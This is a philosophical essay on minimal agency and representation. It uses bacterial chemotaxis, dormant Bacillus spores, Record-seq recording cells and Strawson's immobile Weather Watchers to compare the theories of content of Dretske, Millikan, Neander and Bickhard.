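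But I don't think this excludes *E. coli*. One of its receptors responds to the state of the cell's own energy metabolism, so its swimming depends partly on how the cell is doing. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) also describes how bacteria move away from sugars and amino acids that normally attract them, once the concentration is high enough to upset the cell's osmotic balance or acidity. That might just be a second fixed rule. But Barandiaran and colleagues' formal definition requires only that a system change how it interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain some of the processes that constitute it, and chemotaxis does this in ordinary surroundings.

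It also matters which part of the behaviour one calls an action. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) count something as an action if the system could have gone on differently while everything outside it was the same at that moment. A tumble that comes at a random moment would pass this test. They admit that calling random events actions is counterintuitive, and they rely on further conditions, such as goal-directedness, to exclude them. In the bacterium, chance determines when a particular tumble occurs, but the receptor pathway regulates how likely tumbles are. If the cell has a goal, the goal shows in this regulation, and a single tumble may tell us nothing about it.

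Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, also accepts agency without intentions, but for different reasons. He requires coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that serves its functions and comes from its own central capacities. Swimming and eating can meet this standard, while digestion happens in only a part of the organism. His "natural norms" are standards of doing well or badly that follow from what a creature is and needs, and the creature does not have to represent them. Burge therefore doesn't need a theory of how chemical networks maintain themselves. But he gives less guidance when it is unclear whether behaviour belongs to the whole organism or to a part, as with the switching of the bacterium's motors.

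### Whether self-maintenance excludes robots

A robot that explores a building, avoids the stairs and returns to its charger does more complicated things than a bacterium, but it does not build its own body, and its designers chose its goals. A definition of agency that excludes this robot for these reasons, yet includes a bag of three chemical reactions, seems to confuse being an agent with being alive.

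Barandiaran and colleagues reply that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Their definition requires a network of processes that keep one another going, but these do not have to be chemical reactions. Patterns of brain activity, habits and social practices might also form such networks. A habit, for instance, may last only as long as someone keeps exercising it. A robot whose patterns of behaviour sustained themselves in this way could be an agent without a metabolism. They exclude a system that only satisfies norms from outside, for example by optimising a function that somebody else has fixed.

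A bacterium has to keep working to replace its own parts, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner's parts continue to exist whether or not it runs. The vacuum cleaner can keep itself running by returning to its charger when the battery is low. If it runs out of power on the way, it can sit for a month until its owner plugs it in, and the main loss is to the owner, whose floor isn't cleaned.

In his 2025 restatement, Barandiaran also argues against starting with robots because they depend on people for their design and continued existence, and because outside constraints fully determine how they are organised. This argument seems weaker to me. Domesticated silk moths owe much of their present form to breeders and depend on people to survive, but their caterpillars still act when they eat. *E. coli* did not choose its receptors either. The fact that a goal comes from someone else's design cannot be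 decisive by itself. The better argument concerns what happens to the system when it fails.

The restatement also gives energy a larger role. Barandiaran now calls the second condition "causal asymmetry" and holds that an agent channels energy into work that helps maintain the structures that channel it. The example of the gliding bird showed that one cannot identify the agent by what supplied most of the energy for a particular movement. The two are compatible because a gliding bird still needs a metabolism to hold out its wings.

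Horibe and Suzuki draw a similar line between living systems, which generate their own constraints, and artificial ones, which people design to meet given objectives. But they present it as a spectrum, which seems better suited to a robot that could repair some of its own parts. The objection succeeds against the view that only living things can be agents, which Barandiaran and colleagues do not hold. People who insist that a goal set by a designer is enough would count more machines as agents, but they would have no reason to exclude the bacterium.

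### Measuring influence in both directions

The three conditions give a verdict of yes or no. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a numerical measure in 2005, which they called empowerment. It is the greatest amount of information that a system's outputs could convey to its own later inputs:

empowerment = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *S*′)

Here *A* is the output, or a sequence of outputs, and *S*′ is a later input. *I*(*A*; *S*′) is the mutual information, which measures how much one could learn about the output from the later input. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the available outputs, so empowerment measures the influence a system could have, whether or not the system uses it.

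A system with two outputs, each of which always leads to a different input, has an empowerment of 1 bit. Four outputs with four distinguishable results would give 2 bits. If noise swaps the two-output system's results one time in ten, its empowerment is only about 0.53 bits. If both outputs always lead to the same input, its empowerment is 0. A system with no outputs also has 0, because it has nothing to vary.

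Empowerment depends on the surroundings as well as on the system. In water where the concentration is the same everywhere, the bacterium's receptors receive the same input whether it runs or tumbles, so its empowerment with respect to that input is 0 even though it is swimming. In a gradient, running and tumbling lead to slightly different inputs, so its empowerment is positive. The coin machine's lamp lights up the table but doesn't affect the next toss, so it adds nothing to the machine's empowerment. A system with an empowerment of 0 may therefore still change its surroundings, but those changes don't affect the inputs under consideration.

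The measure also doesn't capture goals. A bacterium whose motors switched entirely at random could have the same empowerment as a healthy one, since both have the same outputs available. The measure can't distinguish the fall from the dive either. Both people could have jumped a moment earlier, and the measure depends on what they could have done, not on whether this particular descent was something they did.

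*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel et al., 2025) adds a measure in the other direction, plasticity, which is how much a system's inputs can influence its later outputs. An agent's outputs are its environment's inputs, and its inputs are the environment's outputs, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The paper also finds a tension between the two that limits how much of both an agent can have.

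The coin machine with its lamp has some plasticity, because the tosses can determine whether the lamp comes on. For example, when the difference is 2, the next toss decides whether the lamp comes on, which conveys 1 bit if heads and tails are equally likely. A clockwork toy that hops the same way whatever happens around it has no plasticity. The bacterium has plasticity, and in a gradient it also has empowerment.

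Without the lamp, the coin machine has no outputs for its inputs to influence, so it scores 0 on both measures. A stone buried in a desert would presumably score the same. But the machine's stored number depends on every toss, and someone who opened the machine could use that number to bet on the coin. Plasticity misses this because it counts an input only when the input affects an output. These measures can help show that a system is not an agent, but finding out whether it observes anything requires measuring how much its internal state depends on its surroundings.

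### What the bacterium lacks

The bacterium registers its surroundings, but Burge holds that it does not perceive them, because it has no perceptual constancies. An example of a constancy is that a book's paper looks white and its ink looks black both in the garden and indoors. White paper reflects perhaps 80 per cent of the light that falls on it and black ink perhaps 5 per cent. If the sun is a hundred times brighter than the lamp indoors, the ink in the garden sends about six times as much light to your eye as the paper does indoors. Your visual system still distinguishes the colour of the surface from the brightness of the lighting.

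*E. coli* seems to do something similar. Its methyl groups let it respond to relative changes in concentration over a wide range, so a rise from 10 units to 11 has roughly the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110. One could argue that the cell discounts the background concentration the way vision discounts the lighting, and that this is a simple constancy.

Although the cell can discount a background, its signal does not separate a change in the water from a change in the cell's own position. If an experimenter suddenly stirs attractant into the water, so that the concentration rises everywhere at once, the cells stop tumbling for a while and swim straight. No direction is better than any other, but the cells receive the kind of input they would get while swimming towards food. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly say that the bacterium has no access to its own displacements. It receives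 a series of intensities, and the space in which we see it moving plays no part in how it works.

Biehl and Polani define perception more broadly, as whatever influence the environment has on a system. If two states of the environment have the same effect on the system's next state, they count as the same perception. The bacterium perceives in this sense, but so does a thermometer, so the term used here is "registering".

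It is harder to say whether the bacterium's states can be wrong. A cell that climbs towards the useless relative of aspartate gets no food from it. Horibe and Suzuki mention that *E. coli* responds to a rise in temperature by suppressing genes for respiration before oxygen runs out. In a warm place with plenty of oxygen, this would prepare the cell badly. When warmth no longer goes with a lack of oxygen, bacteria can evolve to weaken this response. Dretske and Millikan could count states like these as errors, whereas Burge would see failures of function without any inaccuracy. I find Burge's description more natural for the cell that climbs towards the wrong chemical, because the chemistry of binding explains everything it does. The temperature response is less clear, because it is useful only if warmth usually indicates a coming lack of oxygen.

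In *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive*, Matthen distinguishes sensing from perceiving differently. He argues that all living things sense, but that to perceive something is to sense it as distinct from oneself. He calls this an "othering" impression. When you hold a heavy ball, you feel it as something you are supporting and could drop. When you hear a squeal outside the window, it seems to come from a place you could approach.

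A plant can respond to gravity without any such impression. If someone lays a potted plant on its side, small bodies inside certain cells sink to the new bottom, and the cells send a signal that makes the stem bend upwards. The plant's state depends on gravity, but nothing in it presents gravity as external. Matthen makes a similar distinction for darkness, which might make an organism sleepy without the organism sensing that it is dark.

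Plants can do complicated things in this way. When an insect touches a trigger hair on a Venus flytrap, the trap enters an alert state that fades after about twenty seconds. A second touch in that time makes it shut. The trap responds to a pattern in space and time, but Matthen argues that two states and a simple rule are enough to explain this, so the plant does not need to represent the insect or its location.

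A root that follows increasing nutrients may come up against a rock, where every way forward leads to poorer soil for a while. If it could only follow the nutrient gradient, it would be stuck. Matthen points out two ways to escape without representing the distant terrain, which the philosopher Jon Elster thought was necessary. The root can follow a different gradient, such as pressure along the surface of the rock, or grow in random directions until the nutrients increase again. Growing plant parts constantly circle more or less randomly, and gradients bias this movement. The bacterium's tumbles could help it in the same way, by occasionally taking it through poorer water to a richer place beyond.

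Matthen thinks animals show that they can do more than follow a gradient when they take new shortcuts. Edward Tolman and colleagues trained rats to reach food through a roundabout maze, then replaced the maze with straight paths leading out in many directions. The rats ran towards the food, or close to it, although they had never taken that route. Matthen thinks the rats had no signal to follow that grew stronger towards the food, so he concludes that they had an internal map of the places around them. A bacterium has no such map, and would have to climb the gradient again from wherever someone put it down.

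Burge and Matthen could disagree about particular animals. Burge denies that honey bees perceive on their fast flights, while Matthen thinks that bees clearly have othering impressions, because they collect food from distant places and carry it home. But bacteria meet neither criterion. *E. coli* does not separate an object from the changing stimulation the object causes, or place the object in a space outside itself.

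So the case supports the claim that agency does not require perception, provided that the bacterium acts and that perception involves more than being affected by the surroundings. Both assumptions seem reasonable for minimal agency, although under the standard theory the bacterium does not act, because it has no intentions. But it doesn't follow that perception can occur without agency. Showing that would take a separate example, just as bats show that animals can fly without feathers, but it takes an example like the ostrich to show that some feathered animals cannot fly.

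Matthen defines sensing as a capacity to be in states that vary with the circumstances, where each state has the biological function of triggering the organism's normal response. Under this definition, a being that never had any response could not sense anything, however closely its states followed the world. But the response can be a belief, as when seeing a colour makes someone inclined to believe that an object is red, so the definition does not exclude a being that forms beliefs but cannot move. The definition also requires only that a state have this function, and a state can have a function that it is not currently carrying out.

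## Dormant spores and recording cells: storing a signal without using it

In chemotaxis, *E. coli* uses its record of the last few seconds almost immediately, to adjust how soon it tumbles. Other living things, such as a dormant spore or a gut bacterium engineered to record its own gene activity in its DNA, store a signal for hours or weeks before anything uses it. Both come close to being pure observers. An interpretation map could assign a belief to each of their states, but many maps would fit. Theories of content try to answer the question that the coin machine example left open, which is what might single out one map.

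### How a dormant spore adds up signals

When food runs out, the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can turn into a spore, a partly dried-out cell inside a protective coat. A spore can last for years without swimming, feeding or growing, and biologists have found no measurable metabolism in it. It has to germinate when food returns, or it will leave no descendants. But it loses its resistance to heat, drying and poisons when it germinates, so responding to every trace of food would be dangerous.

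In *Electrochemical potential enables dormant spores to integrate environmental signals*, Kikuchi, Galera-Laporta and colleagues (2022) tested whether a spore changes while it stays dormant. They held 2,244 spores in a small flow chamber and gave them a three-minute pulse of L-alanine, an amino acid that triggers germination. Dormant spores look bright under their microscope and turn dark as they take up water during germination. About 95 per cent stayed bright after the pulse. Two hours later the team gave the same pulse again, and about 52 per cent of the remaining spores germinated. The first pulse had evidently changed spores without changing how they looked.

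Their explanation is that the spore loses potassium in steps. A cell that is becoming a spore pumps potassium in, so the finished spore contains much more potassium than the water around it. A dormant spore lacks the energy to run pumps, but channels in its membrane work without energy. In their model, L-alanine opens these channels and some potassium flows out. The channels close when the L-alanine is gone, and the spore cannot replace the potassium it has lost. Germination begins once the potassium falls below a threshold. Neuroscientists describe nerve cells in a similar way, as adding up small inputs until they fire.

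Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spore starts with 100 units of potassium, loses 20 in each pulse and germinates below 70. One pulse leaves it at 80, and a second takes it to 60, so it germinates. A spore that started with 85 would germinate at the first pulse. If that spore lost only 5 units in each pulse, it would need four pulses.

Kikuchi and colleagues made mutant spores that lacked either a protein that imports potassium or one of the potassium channels. Both kinds started with less potassium than ordinary spores. Of the spores without the importer, 42 per cent germinated at the first pulse, and about 94 per cent had germinated after the second. That second pulse triggered roughly nine in ten of the spores that were left, so the first pulse had raised their response about as much as it did in ordinary spores. Of the spores without the channel, 30 per cent germinated at the first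 pulse, but later pulses did not bring the usual increase. In ordinary spores, the response rose by 47 percentage points from one pulse to the next. The rise was only 3 points when the team put so much potassium chloride in the water that little potassium could flow out. With the same concentration of sorbitol, a sugar alcohol that puts a similar osmotic stress on the spores, the rise was 44 points.

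The team also watched a positively charged dye, thioflavin-T, which grew brighter in steps around the edges of spores that stayed dormant. They interpreted these steps as changes in electrical potential as potassium left. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Thioflavin-T does not report on electrochemical potential*, confirmed that the first pulse has a lasting effect but rejected this use of the dye. In their tests, mutant spores lacking most of the coat still responded about two and a half times as strongly to a second pulse, although the dye hardly stained them until germination was well under way. They suspect that the dye sticks to proteins in the coat. They also point out that the effect of a pulse fades with time, and fades faster at higher temperatures, which is hard to explain if the potassium has gone for good.

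de Koster, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A mathematical kinetic model of memory in Bacillus subtilis spore germination*, call the electrical account unlikely. In their model a pulse switches on some of the spore's nutrient receptors, and these prime other channels, which release a calcium compound when germination begins. Receptors and channels return slowly to their resting states, so a second pulse that comes soon enough has a head start. The model reproduces the measured germination curves, but it needs a primed state of the channels that no experiment has yet shown, and its threshold of 50 open channels is arbitrary. Potassium probably matters in some way, because the experiments with mutants and with potassium chloride counted germinated spores and did not rely on the dye. It may not be where the spore stores the effect.

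The philosophical question does not depend on who is right about this. Either way, a pulse of L-alanine primes the spore, making it more ready to germinate. Because its state then depends on the L-alanine it has met, the spore registers its surroundings. While dormant, it affects them only by leaking a little potassium, much as a thermometer draws a little heat from the air.

### Cells that write a record

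Many bacteria defend themselves against viruses with a system called CRISPR. *Recording Biological Information with CRISPR–Cas Systems* (Cherepkova, Tanna and Platt, 2022) describes how one set of proteins takes short pieces of an invader's genetic material and inserts them into a stretch of the bacterium's own DNA, the CRISPR array. The cell later copies these pieces into short RNA molecules, which guide other proteins to find and destroy the same sequence when the invader returns. New pieces nearly always go in at the same end, so the array also preserves the order they arrived in.

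Record-seq uses the writing part of this system. The engineered *E. coli* carry a protein complex from another bacterium, which copies fragments of the cell's own RNA into DNA and inserts them into an array. Cells make RNA from active genes, so the array gradually collects samples of the cell's past gene activity. Schmidt, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Noninvasive assessment of gut function using transcriptional recording sentinel cells*, put these bacteria into the guts of mice and sequenced the arrays afterwards. Ordinary RNA sequencing shows only which genes are active at the moment of sampling, as Zahavi and Segal (2022) explain in *Recording bacterial responses to changes in the gut environment*. After the mice changed diets, the arrays still showed signs of the old diet more than a week later, while ordinary sequencing soon lost them. The arrays also showed whether a mouse's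 gut was inflamed, and how badly.

The bacterium as a whole swims and feeds like ordinary *E. coli*, so it is an agent if they are. But its recording system keeps storing samples that the cell does not use, which makes the system as close to a pure observer as anything in biology.

Fondation Latsis (2023) describes the cells as "their own biographers" and also compares their record to fossils. These comparisons differ because a biography is about somebody and can be inaccurate, while a fossil is only a trace, so any error lies in how a palaeontologist reads it.

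Hugi, Tanna and Platt (2026), in *An end-to-end computational framework for “Record-seq” transcriptional recording data*, show that the protein complex samples RNA unevenly. It takes far more from the stretches next to genes than from the genes, and it favours particular spots, which are much the same from one experiment to the next. Anyone reading the arrays who counted only the pieces within genes would discard much of the evidence. Hugi and colleagues reanalysed the diet experiment, which has 240 samples and about 400 million sequence reads. Researchers infer a diet from a whole population of bacteria, so if anything represents the diet, it is probably not a single cell.

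### Information with a job to do

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske held that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal makes it certain, given what else is fixed. Information in this sense cannot be false. If a fuel gauge sometimes reads full when the tank is empty, a full reading does not carry the information that the tank is full. Dretske later explained error by adding the idea of a function. The gauge's function is to indicate how much fuel there is, and it misrepresents the tank when it fails to do so. Either a designer or natural selection can supply such a function.

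Spores do not meet the strict standard, because they start with different amounts of potassium. In the invented units, a spore at 80 may have started at 100 and received one pulse, or started at 80 and received none. Mutant spores without the importer responded to their first pulse almost as often as ordinary spores responded to their second, 42 per cent against 52. If the potassium level has the function of indicating past nutrients, the mutant's level represents nutrients it never received.

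Critics of Dretske object that hardly any signal in nature makes anything certain. He replied that certainty is relative to background conditions, such as a gauge's wiring being sound. But potassium varies among healthy spores, so this reply does not help much here. It seems better to follow philosophers such as Brian Skyrms, for whom a signal carries information whenever it changes how probable something is. The primed state and the CRISPR array then carry plenty of information, but about too many things. Priming makes it more likely that there has been L-alanine, rotting matter, and perhaps rain. The primed state's function then has to determine which of these it is about.

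In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske asked what difference content makes. When a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and switches on the heating. It can do this only because an electrician connected it to the heating, and the electrician did so because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. So what the strip indicates helps to explain its effect. Dretske thought that in an animal that learns, learning makes the connection instead. A rat has a state that indicates a tone, and that state comes to make the rat press a lever because the tone has repeatedly come with food.

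A spore does not learn in this sense. It inherits the link between nutrients and germination, and selection among its ancestors explains that link. On Dretske's view, the spore's primed state may still have the function of indicating nutrients, but what the state indicates does not explain why this particular spore germinates, in the way that a belief would explain why a person goes to the kitchen. People gave the CRISPR array its function, so it represents in the way a fuel gauge does, and it explains nothing that the bacterium does. A system that never acted could carry information and even have the function of indicating something, but it could not have the kind of content that Dretske thought beliefs have.

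### The user of the signal

Some aquatic bacteria contain chains of tiny magnetic crystals, which line the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field lines slope down into the ground, so a bacterium that swims north along them also swims down towards the mud, away from surface water with more oxygen than it can tolerate. "Misrepresentation" (Dretske, 1986) brought this bacterium into philosophy. A bar magnet held over the water can make the bacterium swim up to the surface and die. The crystals still line up with the field around them, so they are correct if their function is to indicate the field's direction, but wrong if it is to indicate where there is little oxygen. In the bacterium's normal habitat they indicate both, and Dretske saw that information alone does not determine which is their function.

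In "Biosemantics" (1989), Ruth Millikan answers by looking at the consumer, the part of the system that uses the signal. In the bacterium, this is whatever drives it forward. Swimming where the crystals pointed helped the bacterium's ancestors only when it took them to water with less oxygen, and the magnetic field itself was of no use to them. So the crystals' direction stands for the direction of water with little oxygen, and it is false under the bar magnet. Millikan does not require the signal to be reliable. Beavers slap the water with their tails when something alarms them, and the slap can mean danger even though most of the alarms may be false, provided that diving for cover saved enough beavers when the danger was real.

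The real bacterium fits her account a little awkwardly. The magnetic field turns it like a compass needle, and would do so even if the cell were dead, so it is not clear that one part sends a signal and another uses it. The living cells also sense oxygen directly. But her account does not depend on this example, and the spore fits it better because its receptors are separate from its germination machinery.

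Millikan also holds that the simplest signals describe and command at once. The beaver's slap means both that there is danger and that the others should dive, so a beaver that hears it doesn't have to work out what to do. In a 1995 paper she named such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A state that only describes, like a map, is useful only to a creature that can combine it with a separate goal to work out what to do. On this view, removing the command from a simple signal leaves it without a use, and giving it a new one would take more machinery. This counts against the idea that the most elementary kind of mind is a pure observer, to which evolution later added the ability to act.

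The primed state of a spore is a good candidate for a signal of this kind. It means roughly that food is present and that the spore should germinate if a little more arrives. On Millikan's account, the signal is made true by whatever made germinating in that state benefit the spore's ancestors. That was presumably food that lasted, not just two brief exposures to it.

Spores respond to signs of other bacteria as well as to food. L-alanine has a mirror-image form, D-alanine, which comes almost entirely from bacteria and blocks the receptor that L-alanine activates. In *Enantiomer sensing enables social avoidance by bacterial spores*, Comerci, Chou and colleagues (2026) placed *B. subtilis* spores on pads containing the fluid in which 24 other species had grown. With fluid from 16 of the species, fewer than 2.5 per cent of the spores had germinated after two hours. The team then added L-alanine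 to force spores to germinate alongside each species. In about 80 per cent of the pairings, this left fewer living *B. subtilis* a day later than when the spores were left to respond normally.

This sharpens the main objection to Millikan, which is that her theory gives a signal too much content. Germinating benefits a spore only if the food lasts, competitors are few and the spore is not about to be bleached, and it seems absurd that a small loss of potassium could mean all of that. She can reply that a signal is about the conditions that vary with it in a regular way, and that the rest are background. The absence of bleach is background because L-alanine comes and goes regardless of it, but the absence of competitors is not, because D-alanine changes how the receptor responds. So the signal to germinate may well be about food without much competition. Whether the stored state is about this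 too depends on whether D-alanine also makes a pulse prime the spore less. The reply narrows the content and ties it to something biologists can measure, though it may not narrow it to one thing.

In natural CRISPR, the array has a consumer inside the cell. A stored piece of a virus serves as both a description of what has invaded before and a command to proteins to cut it. In Record-seq, the stored pieces match the bacterium's own genes, so if the cell used them as it uses viral pieces, it might cut up its own DNA. The same sequence would then mark an invader for the cell but an active gene for the researcher who reads it. Millikan can count the researcher as the consumer, because people designed the writing and the reading to fit each other. A sample that nobody sequences would still represent something, as an unopened letter does.

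On her theory, a system that had never had a consumer could not represent anything. But the consumer could be a process that only turns what someone sees into a belief, without moving a limb, as long as states of that kind have at some point helped to get something done.

### The part that produces the signal

Karen Neander disagreed with Millikan that what a signal represents depends on the system that uses it. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), she argued that a sensory state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. She drew on experiments in which the biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert moved strips of cardboard past toads. The toads snapped at a strip that moved lengthwise, as a worm does, and mostly ignored one that moved with its long side forward. Certain cells in the toad's brain respond in much the same pattern. Explaining how toads find prey requires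 knowing which visible features these cells respond to, and being nutritious is not a visible feature. On Neander's account, the cells represent something small and elongated that is moving lengthwise, so a toad that snaps at such a strip has seen it correctly even though it isn't food. But some toads with brain damage snap at almost anything that moves, and on her account their cells do misrepresent.

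Neander meant her theory for the senses of animals, and applying it to bacteria stretches it. Stretched in this way, it makes the magnetic crystals represent the direction of the field, so they are right even under the bar magnet. The primed state of a spore represents past L-alanine. Two spores show how far this is from Millikan:

- An ordinary spore meets two brief splashes of L-alanine in a place that has no other food. Its primed state is correct for Neander, because there was L-alanine, and false for Millikan, because germinating will do it no good.
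- A mutant without the potassium importer has never met any L-alanine, but it has just landed somewhere rich in food and empty of competitors. Its state is false for Neander and true for Millikan.

Biologists have reason to talk in both ways. They need to know that the receptors respond to L-alanine to explain how they work, but explaining why spores have such receptors requires knowing what happens to spores that germinate.

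The recording cell is a harder case for Neander because its writing machinery has two histories. In the bacterium it came from, the protein complex presumably had the function of storing pieces of invaders, so storing a piece of the cell's own RNA would be a mistake. But the engineers who moved the complex into *E. coli* intended it to store exactly such pieces. Whether the record is accurate therefore depends on which function counts.

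Her theory allows for pure observers more readily than Millikan's, since content depends on what a state responds to and not on what happens next. The usual objection is that natural selection works through effects, so no part was ever selected merely because something caused it to change. Burge denies for the same reason that detection as such has a biological function. But a function can include a trigger. The job of the pineal gland in the brain is to release the hormone melatonin in the dark, and a gland that released it at noon would be failing, even though the hormone was the right one. This reply seems sound, but the objection is still partly right, because selection favoured the gland for what melatonin does in the body. Similarly, a detector can have its function even if nothing now uses its output, but only if something used the output of its ancestors.

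### Finding out that a state is wrong

None of the three theories so far requires a system to be able to detect that its own state is wrong. For Millikan, the magnetic crystals would be wrong under the bar magnet even if the bacterium could not sense oxygen and the mistake could be discovered only by an outsider, such as a biologist who measured the oxygen in the water. Mark Bickhard argues that if only an outsider can detect that a state is wrong, the state represents nothing for the system that has it. On his account, a state has content by indicating what the system could do and what would result. For example, a frog's visual state indicates that flicking its tongue in a certain direction will lead to swallowing something. If the frog flicks its tongue and swallows nothing, the indication was false, and the frog itself can register this and do something else.

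The primed state of a spore fails this standard. A spore that germinates where the food has run out will probably die, and nothing in it compares that result with what the priming led it to do. The fading of the priming effect isn't a correction either, because it happens the same way whether or not more food is coming. A swimming *E. coli* does a little better, because the result of one movement affects the next. When a run takes it into water with less food, it soon tumbles.

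The array fails more completely because the bacterium never tests it, though people can. Zahavi and Segal describe how Schmidt and colleagues found from the records that certain genes were more active when the mice had a less varied diet. They suspected that these genes let the bacteria live on sugars from the gut lining, so they predicted that bacteria without two of the genes would lose out on that diet. An experiment showed that they did. If the prediction had failed, the researchers would have learned that part of their interpretation was wrong. This is the sort of test Bickhard asks for, but it is passed by the whole laboratory, including the mice and bacteria, rather than by the bacterium alone.

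One objection is that Bickhard asks too much. Someone may believe that it rained in Lisbon on the day her great-grandmother was born and never be able to check, but her belief is still about Lisbon. Bickhard can reply that she only needs to be able to find errors in beliefs of that general sort, which she can. A more awkward objection is that a pure observer could also detect some of its own errors. The coin machine could store a prediction of each toss and register whether it came true, without producing any outputs. Bickhard holds that receiving inputs alone lets a system tell one kind of situation from another but gives it no information about what the situations are. That may be true of a thermometer, but it is less obvious for a machine that predicts what comes next. His theory needs some further reason why only the results of the machine's own actions should count.

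### Whether past use or a human reader is enough

| Theory | Primed state of a spore | Record in the gut bacterium | System that never acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Has the function of indicating nutrients, but is not like a belief | Represents as a gauge does | Can indicate, but its content explains nothing it does |
| Millikan | Food that will last, and a command to germinate | Gene activity, for the people who read it | Represents only if its states are meant for some consumer |
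| Neander | Past L-alanine | Depends on whose function counts | Can represent, if its ancestors used such states |
| Bickhard | Nothing | Nothing, for the bacterium | Represents nothing |

Suppose a biologist deletes whatever a spore needs in order to germinate but leaves its receptors alone. L-alanine still primes the spore, but it can never germinate. For Neander, the primed state represents what it always did. Millikan can agree, because on her account functions come from history, and a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. This spore would be a pure observer whose states can be wrong. But those states have content only because of selection on the spore's ancestors. If the biologist could somehow breed such spores for a million years, selection would no longer maintain their receptors, and it would become hard to say that the receptors still had a function.

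If a chance chemical event produced a molecule-for-molecule copy of an ordinary spore, the copy would become primed and germinate in exactly the same way. According to historical theories, however, its states would represent nothing, because it has no ancestors. Many people find this hard to accept. Defenders of these theories answer that a chance copy of a heart would have no function either, and that we have trouble believing this only because we never meet such copies. Bickhard avoids the problem by making content depend on what the system can do now, but he therefore denies content to the spore that cannot germinate.

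A comparison by Zahavi and Segal helps to show that being read by a human is different from having had a past use. Sugar in the blood attaches itself to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached tells a doctor how high a patient's blood sugar has been over about three months. Nobody designed this, and the body does not use it. After heavy bleeding, the figure can be too low, because the patient has many new red cells that have not had time to collect sugar. A doctor who trusts the figure is then mistaken, but the haemoglobin isn't, because it carries only a trace of past blood sugar and not an account of it.

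Record-seq is different because people built it to be read. A patent, *Transcriptionally Recording Cell Composition and Method for Non-Invasive Assessment of Gut Function*, claims its use for monitoring a patient's diet and diagnosing disease, although ISAPP-SFA's *Could a bacteria in yogurt diagnose diseases?* reports that it is not yet ready for the clinic. Given those purposes, the record can be wrong, for example if the arrays indicate inflammation in a healthy gut. But the purposes belong to the people, so if another laboratory used the same bacteria to look for a pollutant, different arrays would count as wrong even though the bacteria had not changed. A human reader can therefore make the record represent something without making the bacterium an observer of it. The reader is also an agent, who chose the question and fed the mice.

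## Strawson's Weather Watchers: minds that cannot move

A spore's primed state and a gut bacterium's record have so little content that philosophers can doubt whether they have any. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson instead imagined beings with minds much like ours and no behaviour at all. He called them Weather Watchers, and they are rooted to the ground. A Watcher sees the sky and hopes for rain. It watches a seed come to rest between two rocks beside a river, thinks a tree may soon grow there, and hopes one will. It cannot shelter the seed or point it out to a neighbour, and it has no disposition to do either.

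Milligan (2007) explains in *Whimsical Desires* that Strawson uses "behaviour" to mean what other people could observe, so the restriction doesn't cover mental arithmetic. A Watcher might count the clouds or turn its attention from the river to the sky, like Watzl's motionless listener at the concert. It would be a pure observer with an active mind. Milligan thinks that a paralysed person keeps her dispositions to act and is frustrated partly because they lead to nothing. A Watcher has no such dispositions, so it never strains to reach the seed.

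Behaviourists held that to be in a mental state is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Few philosophers now hold this view, but many still assume that believing or wanting something partly consists in a link with behaviour. Strawson calls this assumption neobehaviourism. It implies that wanting rain is at least partly a tendency to do whatever one thinks will bring rain. If Weather Watchers are possible, neobehaviourism is false, and minds go together with behaviour on Earth only because of how animals happen to have evolved.

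Strawson gives experience the central role that neobehaviourists give to behaviour. He defines a mental being as one that has experiences, or is at present equipped to have them. One of his examples is a machine that sorts circles from squares by letting them through a round hole and a square hole. A person can do the same sorting, but he assumes that the machine experiences nothing and so has no mind. By the same standard, a bacterium's swimming doesn't show that it has a mind. Strawson admits that he is setting out an intuition here, not arguing for it. A neobehaviourist can therefore reject the definition, so the example of the Weather Watchers has to be convincing without it.

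### Space, language and a mobile youth

A Watcher believes that the seed lies between two rocks, so it needs some idea of space. Strawson considers the objection that a being that cannot move could not have one, because thinking of the rocks as over there requires grasping at least roughly how to get to them. He also considers the objection that a being that never spoke could not have elaborate thoughts if those need words, because people learn words by speaking and having others correct them.

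The part of Strawson's tale that he calls the rooting story helps with both objections. In it the Watchers are active when young and take root later. By then a Watcher may have walked all over its valley and talked to its neighbours, and it need not forget what distance is or what "rain" means when it takes root. The objections would then show at most that thinking about space, or thinking in words, requires having acted in the past.

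This makes the Watchers easier to accept, but less of a threat to anyone who thinks that minds depend on action, because the Watchers' minds could still depend on what they did before they took root. To rule out any role for past action, a Watcher would have to sprout from the ground already rooted, with the same brain as one that had walked there. Whether its thoughts were about rocks and rivers would depend on how much content depends on history, as it did for the chance copy of a spore. Dretske and Millikan would have reason to deny that they were if the Watcher had sprung up by accident, but could accept it if the Watcher belonged to a species whose ancestors had moved about, because selection could then have given its brain states their functions.

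### Wanting rain

Another objection is that a Watcher cannot want rain if wanting something consists in being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. Strawson replies that people want many things that they don't think they can influence. Roughley agrees in *Wanting and Affect*, giving spectator sports and the weather as examples. He adds the case of a mother who wants her child to apologise without her prompting. If she did something to bring the apology about, she would not get what she wanted.

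A neobehaviourist may answer that a football supporter would help her team if she could, so she has the disposition to help and lacks only the opportunity. Milligan thinks this makes dispositions too easy to have. By the same reasoning, Milligan is disposed to create universes, because he would do so if he became a god with that power. Strawson holds that the conditions that trigger a disposition cannot include turning its owner into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the chemicals in Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, since it would applaud if someone arranged it into a person like him. Giving a Watcher limbs, and nerves to run them, would also turn it into an agent, so what it would then do doesn't show that it already has a disposition to act.

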